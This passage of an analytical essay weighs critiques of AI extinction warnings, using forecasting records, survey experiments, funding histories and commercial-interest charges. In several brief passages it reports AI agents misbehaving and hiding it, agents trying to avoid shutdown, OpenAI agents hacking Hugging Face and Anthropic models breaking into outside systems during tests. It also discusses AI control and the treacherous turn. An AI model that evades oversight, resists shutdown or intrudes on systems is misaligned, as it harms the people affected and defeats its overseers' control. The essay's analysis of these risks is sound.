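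Still, a machine's lack of a body protects us less than it seems to. Stalin had other people arrest millions for him, and a machine with money could hire people, who might not know whom they were working for. Thousands of companies might also each buy the machines that made sense for them, as in Critch and Russell's scenario, until the economy was largely automated without humanity ever having clearly decided to automate it.

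Marcus has a good case against sudden extinction soon after the first superintelligence appears. His case against permanent loss of control is weaker, because that wouldn't require a machine to find and kill the people in the submarines.

Kapoor and Narayanan think that people who worry about AI treat a rogue agent as catastrophic in itself because they assume there is no end to the things it could do. They argue that it would be better to identify the specific routes to serious harm, such as cyberattacks and engineered diseases, and defend against each one. These defenses would be worth building even if no AI ever went rogue, since criminals could use the same routes, but they wouldn't protect anyone from a route that nobody had thought of.

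The remaining checkpoint comes before a superintelligence exists. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in *Enlightenment Now*, "The way to deal with this threat is straightforward: don't build one." This is sound advice, and roughly what Hinton and Bengio asked for when they signed the 2025 statement. Swoboda and colleagues think this checkpoint is the most promising, but it works only if people recognise a dangerous system before they finish it and then agree not to finish it. No leading company joined the pause proposed in 2023, and OpenAI's own pause in September 2026 fell far short of an agreement.

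### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google in a dispute in 2020, sees warnings about extinction as a diversion by people who are investing heavily in AI. She and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, co-wrote a reply to the 2023 pause letter with others. The reply argued that the harms of AI are already here and come from what people and corporations do with it. Bender also denies that language models understand anything, so she rejects both the claim that the extinction risk is real and the priority others give it.

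The June 2023 Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that talk of an AI doomsday does harm in two ways. It encourages countries to race for an all-powerful technology, which brings in investment and weakens the case for regulation, and it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Lennard (2026) renewed the complaint six days after Coxon resigned, saying in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of apocalypse or redemption distracts us from data centres and AI weapons.

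*Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 response to *Nature*, argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. This argument, like Russell's comparison with fire insurance, doesn't settle how to divide a budget. The critics also make a testable claim, that attention to extinction reduces attention to everything else.

#### The Zurich experiments

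Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in all for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They preregistered the experiments, committing in advance to how they would run and analyse them, so they couldn't go looking for a convenient result afterwards. The participants came from the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digital research programme of Zurich's universities.

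Participants saw news headlines about AI. Some described it as a catastrophic risk, some described its immediate effects on society, such as bias, and others described its possible benefits. If reading about catastrophe distracts people from bias and similar problems, participants who saw headlines about catastrophic risk should have become less concerned about those problems.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, reports that the headlines about existential risk raised concern about catastrophes without lowering concern about present harms. People were already much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophes. Hoes told the University of Zurich that the discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present ...".

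The experiments are large and the design suits the question, but there are three limits:

- Participants read some headlines in a survey. Years of coverage might affect them differently.
- Saying that you are concerned costs nothing. A person can be worried about bias and extinction at once, but can't give the same £50 to two charities.
- The participants were members of the public. The review points out that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

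The last limit matters most because distraction is most plausible in institutions. If a parliament has time for only one AI bill this year, a bill on superintelligence may well displace one on biased hiring software, even if the public is very concerned about both. The review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas have made documented harms less visible in this way.

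#### What happened in politics?

Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that fear of extinction had distracted politicians and companies from AI's more immediate harms. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Companies still worry about everyday embarrassments, as Google did when it withdrew an image generator that produced historically inaccurate pictures. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument "lacks empirical support", though they grant there could be some trade-offs.

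These are a few examples, not a systematic count. One of the seven researchers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned on extinction risk for years. But later events point the same way. The local votes against data centres came only seven weeks after Lennard complained that people were being asked to ignore them.

Another study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and suggests that extinction doesn't hold people's attention well. Messages about jobs and children were the most likely to mobilise them, and those about existential risk came last in every demographic group. The study predates the warnings of September 2026, which may have changed the order. If the order still holds, warnings of extinction draw less attention away from present harms than campaigners against those harms suppose.

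*Nature*'s argument that talk of extinction fuels a race to build AI is harder to dismiss. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that such talk increased investment, and think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the boom. They may be right about the boom, but fear of AI was one reason OpenAI and Anthropic were founded. Unlike the charge of distraction, though, this argument suggests that the warnings made the danger worse, so it is hardly a reason to doubt that the danger exists.

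### Did any critics change their minds after September 2026?

Kapoor and Narayanan moved a little towards the worriers. On 14 September they wrote that their original essay had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test models, before anyone adopts them. They said they had been "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions" and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields, such as hacking, while remaining poor at others.

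They now want more spending on *AI control*, which limits what an agent can do even if its goals are wrong. They think an extra dollar spent on it would do more good than one spent on alignment. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do. In November they and Rishi Bommasani announced a research organisation, STABL, which will try to measure how close AI is to improving itself, a possibility they said they took seriously.

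They kept their main thesis and argued that the summer's incidents support it. The agents misbehaved while they were still far from able to cause serious harm and were bad at hiding what they did, so the public found out early and reacted fiercely. This is some evidence against a sudden treacherous turn by a machine that had never misbehaved before. But it is weaker than it looks, because the agents people catch are bound to be the ones that were bad at hiding.

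Marcus still called extinction an absurd fantasy, but he defended Coxon against personal attacks and thought it valuable to learn what people at the companies believe. He also accepted that machines will presumably be superintelligent eventually. Jordan called the calls for a slowdown "theater".

Pinker spent the autumn arguing with the blogger Scott Alexander. Pinker declined a live debate because he thought it would be too confrontational to be a good way of finding the truth. Alexander then challenged what he considered dishonourable public writing on the subject in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). Pinker returned to the argument on 23 November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which still distinguished between AI safety and "AI doom".

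If anything, LeCun became more scornful. By October he was calling Amodei "deluded" and saying he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

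## Do past forecasting failures discredit the present warnings?

Sceptics also have a shorter argument, which needs no theory of how machines would behave. AI's leading scientists have often predicted human-level machines, and the machines have not turned up on time. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists the failed forecasts of Simon, Minsky and Good. It adds one by Moravec, who was confident that computers would have humanlike abilities by around 2010. In full, the argument runs like this:

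1. Since the 1950s, some of the best-informed people in AI have predicted human-level machines within about a generation.
2. Whenever a deadline has passed, they have turned out to be wrong.
3. They were confident because of recent progress, and today's forecasters are confident for the same reason.
4. So today's forecasts of AGI within a few years deserve little weight.
5. Warnings of extinction assume that such machines are coming soon, so they deserve little weight either.

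According to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), four of the five well-known recent forecasts that it had settled by September were wrong. Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Amodei expected it to be writing 90% of code by then, and Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce that year. Hinton thought hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would soon replace them, and has since admitted his mistake. Two days after Coxon resigned, Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, held Hinton's mistake against people who warn about AI.

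Both websites are selective. The Archive lists every forecast as either falsified or open, with no category for forecasts that came true. The Ledger grades the "loudest" predictions, which tend to be bold. Most researchers never made a famous forecast. When the British AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the 1970s, most apparently did not expect human-level AI by 2014.

### Armstrong and Sotala's count

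Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked at the record more systematically in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Armstrong worked at Bostrom's institute and Sotala at Yudkowsky's, so the best-known study of failed AI forecasts came from two organisations that were worried about AI. Researchers at Yudkowsky's institute had searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

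Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If someone gave a range, such as 2020 to 2040, he used the midpoint, and if someone named a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. He counted each survey as one prediction, using its median, so Michie's whole survey had the same weight as one enthusiast's prediction.

The predicted dates were often fifty years apart. The most common forecast was 16 to 25 years ahead, made by 21 of 62 experts and 13 of 33 non-experts. A forecast at that range is convenient because it makes the forecaster's work sound important but can't embarrass them until late in their career. The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that researchers predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, and found little truth in it, since only 12 of 55 dates fell within five years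 of the forecaster's expected death.

They had expected experts to do badly, because experts are best at tasks they repeat often and get quick feedback on. A weather forecaster learns every evening whether it rained, while someone who predicts AGI for 2045 must wait until 2045. They also thought nobody could put a reliable date on an advance that needs a new insight, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

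Their most striking finding, that experts predict no differently from amateurs, rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that their spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert. It had a column for how people had reached their predictions, and 62 entries in it read "expert authority", which roughly meant that they relied on expert intuition and gave no reasons. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups, and the "experts" included the journalist who had quoted Minsky in *Life*. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the forecasts again by who had made them:

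| Who made the forecast | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but people who had chosen to work on AGI made predictions similar to those of futurists, while other AI researchers were more cautious. Presumably people who think AGI is near are more likely to work on it, which is a reason to give less weight to dates predicted by companies founded to build it. The table doesn't show who was most accurate.

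The forecasts still disagree widely after the correction, so most of them must be badly wrong. But only 15 of the 95 had failed by 2012, since most of the dates were still in the future, and 15 failures are rather few to support a general rule.

### Recent forecasts have been too slow

Grace and colleagues report that researchers in AI Impacts' surveys gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2061 when asked in 2016, by 2060 when asked in 2022, and by 2047 when asked in 2023. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 38 and then to 24, whereas it would have stayed constant if AI were always twenty years away.

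ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys, so researchers were probably reacting to progress they had not foreseen. Not every date moved closer. The date for automating all human occupations went from 2136 to 2164 and then to 2116, and researchers subsequently gave later dates for 15 of the 18 narrower tasks in the 2016 survey. Wording also affected the answers. In 2023, people asked for the year in which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving put it 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for its chance of arriving by certain years implied 34 years.

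Forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Karger's team ran, also underestimated AI. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The tournament's experts had given this an 8.6% chance by then, and its superforecasters 2.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Across this and three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, the experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and the superforecasters 9.7%. Both groups expected green hydrogen to be cheaper than it turned out to be, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

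A more worried group of 421 people, mostly early in their careers, did better when Epoch AI, a research organisation, scored their forecasts for 2025. Three quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would turn out extremely badly, and half expected HLMI by 2030.

| End of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
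| Software problems solved | 88% | 80.9% |
| Hacking-contest tasks solved | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks done | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics problems solved | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

On the whole, these forecasters did not overestimate what AI would be able to do, but they did overestimate how much the public would care. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, so one year's results couldn't show which group was right about the longer run.

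Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and only company leaders had been mostly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders promise within six months takes six to 18 months. Amodei's failed forecast about code fits this rule, since AI was writing over 80% of the approved code at his company by May 2026.

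Forecasters did worst on mathematics. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, quoted by Todd, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports that the median member of a panel of 339 experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. Eric Schmidt was one of the few who predicted such an early solution, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

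*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described an especially fast path to superintelligence, and Todd estimates that events have moved at 70% to 90% of its pace. Yet its revenue forecast was too low. It projected that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

Todd's scoring covers a short period and relies heavily on test scores, which are easy to count. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have much effect on employment or economic output, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Still, if the missed deadlines of the 1970s are evidence against people who say AGI is close, as sceptics argue, then the missed forecasts of 2022 and 2024 are also evidence against people who say it is decades away.

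### Timing, capability and danger

A warning about AI usually combines a claim about when AGI will arrive, a claim about how capable it will be, and a claim that it will be dangerous. Past forecasts are mostly evidence about the first claim.

Many of the people who got the dates wrong correctly predicted what machines would eventually do. Simon predicted that a computer would become chess champion and prove an important new theorem, and both happened, though decades late. People who predicted what machines couldn't do have a poor record too. Lighthill thought that reading handwriting was out of reach, and only recently many experts thought the same of the hardest problems in mathematics.

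Missed dates are even weaker evidence about danger. Suppose two people both think that superhuman AI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, but one expects such AI in 2000 and the other in 2060. When 2000 passes without it, the first person has been wrong about the date but has learned nothing about whether people could control such a machine. Most of the famous failures also came from enthusiasts such as Simon and McCarthy, who weren't warning anyone. Armstrong and Sotala treated Omohundro's claim that AI would have dangerous drives as a different type of prediction and left it out of their count because it had no date. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) later included a case study of the claim.

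So the sceptic's last step doesn't follow, at least as a reply to the general argument for danger. It has more force against the most urgent warnings. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027. Losing control within three years, to which Christiano gave a 15% chance, would also require very fast progress. Seventy years of missed dates are a good reason to be less confident that progress will be that fast, but not to rule it out.

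The failures also cast doubt on numerical estimates of the danger. If experts predict dates badly because they get so little feedback, they should be even worse at predicting catastrophe, where they have had none. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that p(doom) has no data behind it. She is right that Hubinger's 10% is not a measurement, but the same objection applies to LeCun's confidence that there is nothing to worry about.

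The tournament's short-term results don't show whose estimate of extinction risk to believe. When 38 of its 172 questions had been settled, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy and their view of the long-term risks. The superforecasters, who gave a much lower chance of extinction from AI than the experts did, were less accurate than the experts on the AI questions. That is weak grounds for dismissing their low figure, because the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate and weapons.

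### GPT-2 and other false alarms

Some warnings about danger have proved overstated. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a text for several paragraphs. The company released only a small version at first because it feared people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure it was right, but many news outlets ran headlines calling the model too dangerous to release. Some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity.

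OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August. By then two computer science graduates had built and published their own copy. In November OpenAI released the full model and said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". No wave of fake news followed. Anyone could now use the model, so the delay can't explain why so little happened. The fear of what people would do with GPT-2 was evidently exaggerated.

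The GPT-2 episode is a fair reason to be suspicious when a company says its new product is frighteningly powerful. But OpenAI feared misuse, and never suggested that the model might escape control or kill anyone. That fear was also partly just early, because people later used better models to write spam and scams. Hinton's mistaken forecast about radiologists has even less to do with extinction, because it was about jobs.

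A better example for the sceptic is Yudkowsky's warning, in the late 1990s, of a global catastrophe caused by weapons made from molecular machines. More than 25 years later, nobody has built such weapons. This doesn't refute his current warnings about AI, which rest on different reasons, but it shows that he has overestimated the urgency of a speculative danger before.

### How could a forecast of extinction fail?

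Nobody would be around to check a correct forecast of human extinction, so every such forecast that people have checked has been wrong. The long record of failed forecasts is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and counting the failures can't show whether such forecasts are ever right.

We can test ordinary forecasts by checking many of them together. If someone gives a 10% chance of rain on a hundred days, it should rain on about ten of them. Extinction could happen only once, and a single decade without it is little evidence against a low probability. Suppose you think it equally likely that Hubinger is right about a 10% risk over ten years and that the true risk is zero. If humanity is still here in 2036, your confidence in Hubinger should fall only from 50% to about 47%, because he also thought we would probably survive. Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% has no deadline, so surviving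 to any particular date can't prove it wrong.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the boldest claim, which is also the easiest to refute, because they would plainly be wrong if somebody built a superintelligence and people lived. But years that pass without a superintelligence don't count against them, and they think nobody should build one to test the claim.

People also misremember what forecasters said. Coxon said that AI "could" kill us all by the end of the decade. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, worries that repetition turns such a possibility into a date. Shendruk, for example, correctly quoted Hubinger as saying "within the next decade" but then described this as a chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues had to add a note explaining that 2027 was only their single most likely year for AGI, and that they thought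 it more likely than not to come later. If 2027 passes without AGI, many people will probably still say the forecast was wrong.

Davila Montenegro, a physicist, asks forecasters to define the event, state their assumptions and say which observations would change their minds. This is a reasonable request that both sides could meet without waiting for a catastrophe. Those who expect machines to seek power could predict how often agents will try to avoid being switched off as they become more capable, and those who don't could say how many such attempts would worry them. Bostrom's treacherous turn makes the results harder to interpret, because if overseers caught agents misbehaving less often over time, the agents might have become either safer or better at hiding their misbehavior.

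## Did evidence, money or social influence spread the concern?

Few people can judge a forecast of extinction for themselves, so many go by how many experts share the fear. How much that should count depends on what made the experts afraid. There are five common explanations, and they differ about who should have become worried and when:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Surprising capabilities | Worry rises soon after impressive new systems appear |
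| Persuasion | Worry rises among people who hear the arguments, whatever AI can do at the time |
| Funding | Worry follows grants, fellowships and jobs, and fades if the money does |
| Commercial interest | Warnings come mostly from people who gain by sounding powerful, or from rules that burden their rivals |
| Permission | People who were already worried speak up once respected colleagues have |

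### Did minds change, or only what people said?

Public warnings multiplied between 2016 and 2023, but the median researcher in AI Impacts' surveys gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome in both years. Researchers' willingness to speak out therefore seems to have changed more than their average belief, as the permission theory predicts.

Some people inside the companies describe the same thing. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that Coxon said senior colleagues were more frightened in private than they admitted to the press, and that scientists at Anthropic and OpenAI backed him within the week. A Fortune commentator (2026) thought Coxon's lack of detail might even help, because others could now speak without having to prove anything.

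But the unchanged median fits the capabilities theory nearly as well, because researchers had to assume in their answers that machines better than people at every task would exist. Someone who now expects such machines 13 years sooner than before, as the median researcher did in 2023, can give the same answer and still be far more worried.

The median could also have hidden a rise in concern. The field grew quickly, so less worried newcomers may have cancelled out a rise among researchers already in the field. People also like round numbers, and someone whose estimate went from 4% to 7% might type "5" both times. And the 350 or so people who signed the extinction statement, some of whom weren't AI researchers, could all have changed their minds without moving the median of a field with tens of thousands of members.

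Persuasion explains the spread of concern less well. Bengio heard the argument from his own student for years but didn't act on it until ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed his mind. Arguments do have some effect, though. Soares's talk at Harvard, for example, influenced newcomers.

New systems don't frighten everyone. GPT-4 did not alarm LeCun, and public worry fell in 2024 while the models were still improving. Among scientists, new systems seem mainly to alarm people who, like Hinton and Bengio, already accepted much of the argument that a superhuman machine would be hard to control.

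### Where did the money come from?

For years there was hardly any money for research on AI risk. In January 2015 Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research, a very large sum for the field. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, also began making grants in the field that year. It gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, and was renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025.

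The Centre for Effective Altruism put all spending on AI safety in 2017 at about $9 million. (This evidently leaves out the $30 million over three years that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI in 2017, in return for a seat on its board.) In Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), the foundation estimates that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to fight climate change as to AI safety. Since climate giving was $9 billion to $15 billion, that implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety in 2024. Manifund (2026), a platform for funding small projects, lists what Coefficient Giving's AI fund has given since:

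| Year | Grants | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 189 | $324.3 million |
| 2026, part of the year | 75 | $240.6 million |

The foundation gave more than $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), so roughly a third went to AI.

The dates fit poorly with the theory that funding spread the concern. The median estimate of disaster was the same in 2016, before most of this money existed, as in 2023, after it had grown many times over. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 was also something like a natural experiment. It brought down a fund that had committed more than $100 million that year, much of it to AI safety and preventing pandemics. If concern depended on grants, it should have weakened. Instead, the pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement all followed within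 seven months.

Individual cases don't fit the money explanation well either. Stuart Russell was warning about AI by 2013, three years before Open Philanthropy gave $5.6 million to start his research centre at Berkeley. In 2017 it gave $2.4 million to AI researchers in Montreal, including Bengio, who became seriously alarmed only six years later. If funding shaped researchers' beliefs, AI companies should have had far more influence than philanthropists, because they have far more money. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it first sold shares to the public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), more than a hundred times what philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2024.

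But the money did build institutions. Open Philanthropy gave millions to the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement. It also paid for part of the AI Impacts survey and supported BlueDot Impact, whose courses have trained more than 4,500 people. It supports MATS, a research programme that says 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. Most of them were presumably interested in the subject when they applied, so the figure doesn't show that the programme changed their minds. But a worried student who can't find a job in AI safety will probably work in another field. Grants can keep such people in AI safety and give them a platform, which makes concern more visible even if the grants persuade nobody.

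A small number of donors with similar views has had a great deal of say over which dangers get studied. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, one of the two main outside groups OpenAI brought in was Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving helped start and still funds (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, told Scientific American that more and more people were having second thoughts about letting effective altruists set the agenda for AI.

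### Is the fear part of an ideology?

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe a community that sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, its own research and prize competitions. A newcomer might read about the danger on a forum, get advice from an organisation that ranks it among the world's most pressing problems, win a grant from a donor who agrees, and publish work that the next newcomer reads, all without anyone having to persuade an outsider.

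This is a fair description of much of the field, and a reason to worry that its members make the same mistakes. But most fields, including cancer research, have fellowships, prizes and their own journals, so having them doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. It matters more whether people who disagree can get a hearing. In 2023 Open Philanthropy held an essay contest to test its own views on AI, and "Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default" won one of the prizes. That is a good sign, though it is harder to make a career of sceptical work than to win a prize for one essay.

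Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a more hostile case in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the last of which is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. These movements overlap in their members, their donors and their hopes for a future in which technology transforms humanity.
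2. They inherited ideas from the eugenics movement of the early 20th century, including a ranking of people by intelligence.
3. Their followers see AGI as the way to utopia, and fear extinction because it would mean losing that utopia.
4. So the race to build AGI and the fear of AGI have the same source, and both distract from the people whom AI already harms.
5. Nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, so engineers should build AI for specific tasks instead.

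Much of the history is true. Bostrom and many of Yudkowsky's early followers were on the extropians mailing list, Yudkowsky set out to hasten the singularity before he tried to prevent a bad one, and people who feared AGI founded companies to build it. Torres was once a longtermist and knows these movements first-hand. Many people who fear extinction would also agree with the last step of the argument.

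But the bundle explains the early enthusiasts better than it explains the scientists. Turing and Wiener warned about machines decades before most of these movements existed, and Hinton spent his career working on neural networks, not planning a utopia. People can also object to human extinction without any theory about the far future. The charge that the movements inherited something from eugenics is a serious one against their values, but even if true, it has no bearing on whether people could switch off a superhuman machine.

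Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. A considerable share of the papers tied the loss of control to AI becoming conscious or self-aware. One, for example, argued that AI would develop motives once it became aware of its own mortality.

These papers deserve the criticism, but the core argument does not depend on AI being conscious. The reviewers considered only publications in two academic databases, though they acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate, so they may have missed some of the best and worst arguments. They also credit the investor Marc Andreessen with helping to make existential risk central to American policy, which is odd because he is one of the best-known opponents of the idea that AI threatens human survival.

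### Do companies profit from fear?

Critics who say the warnings serve commercial interests make two versions of the charge, one about hype and one about rules. Richard Seymour makes the hype version in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), arguing that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. The media scholar Serazio (2026) makes a gentler version in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. He thinks a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising, because an AI that can wipe out civilisation can surely handle some of your emails.

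The other version is *regulatory capture*, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. David Sacks, who was President Trump's chief AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulation that would sideline its competitors, and LeCun has argued much the same, according to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026). The best evidence for this is probably Altman's testimony to the US Senate in May 2023, in which he proposed a government agency to license the most powerful models. Start-ups may not be able to afford the lawyers that a licence requires, while large companies can.

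Big companies mostly haven't welcomed strict rules, which counts against the charge that they want such rules in order to crush start-ups. California's bill on catastrophic risks, which the Center for AI Safety helped to draft, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for weaker terms, got many of them, and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. By 2025 Altman was telling senators that it would be disastrous to make companies get government approval before releasing a model. This looks more like an effort by the companies to keep the rules on themselves light.

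Both versions also get the order of events wrong for many of the people involved. Before they had much to sell, Legg and Altman said that AI might destroy humanity. They may have had other reasons to exaggerate later, but their belief can't have come from a sales pitch.

### Were the warnings of September 2026 marketing?

The timing of some of the warnings looked suspicious. Anthropic announced in June that it had submitted a draft filing for a share offering, and days later it suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing". When Hubinger wrote in September that AI could kill all humans, the offering was about ten weeks away. Axios reported that many people saw his post as either a terrible blunder or a calculated attempt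 to spread fear.

Investors didn't seem to mind the warnings. In *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026), an analyst at the ratings agency S&P answers "No" when asked whether investors care about an AI apocalypse. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the warnings might even help, because governments and companies would have to buy AI to defend themselves against AI. Others feared the warnings could backfire if they led the White House to take a stake in the company.

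Still, the warnings would have been a strange way to advertise Anthropic. Coxon had resigned, and he accused the company of gambling with people's lives. The Fortune commentator praised him for giving up his Anthropic shares, although he left before he was due to receive any. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), he joined more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading. They wanted the government to ban AI that builds better AI, and companies rarely advertise a product by calling for a ban on it. Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic and so had more to gain, said publicly that the company had no plan for making superintelligence safe.

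Anthropic's prospectus, which describes the company to investors, is a better place to look for marketing. Its risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, and warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). It also discloses that four Anthropic models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Mowshowitz thought the prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot".

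Both descriptions can be accurate, because a company has legal reasons to list a danger even if it would rather not emphasize it. But if Anthropic had believed that fear of extinction sold shares, it would hardly have played it down to prospective investors. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that the prospectus even lists the company's views on safety as a business risk, because they could bring "political backlash".

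None of this rules out a conflict of interest at Anthropic. Dario Amodei's fortune rose from just over $14 billion to $22.7 billion with the offering (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*), although he and the other founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. A company that loses nothing when its staff predict disaster also has little reason to silence them. So commercial interest may help explain why Anthropic tolerated the warnings, but it poorly explains why Coxon and Hubinger believed them.

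Other people have risked or given up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise never to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later backed down. Hinton gave up his job at Google. Russell had no AI company to promote.

Dismissing the danger can be self-interested too. LeCun runs a company that stands to gain if the methods his rivals use fall short, and Sacks made his career as a technology investor. Anyone who sells AI, invests in it or has spent decades building it has a reason to hope that it is safe. Ignoring people because of their motives would therefore exclude many who dismiss the danger, not only people who worry about it.

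### Does it matter where a belief came from?

Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is called the *genetic fallacy*. A man might believe that smoking causes cancer only because his mother told him so to save money on cigarettes, but he would still be right. Similarly, a superhuman machine could escape control even if every donor to AI safety were irrational and every chief executive were only trying to sell a product.

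But the origin of a belief does affect how much we should learn from people holding it. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that advanced AI is very dangerous. You ask ten experts, each of whom has a 60% chance of saying "dangerous" if it is and a 40% chance if it isn't. All ten say "dangerous". If they reached their views independently, your estimate should rise to about 86%. If nine of them copied the tenth, it should rise only to 14%. If a donor paid all ten to say it whatever they found, it should stay at 10%.

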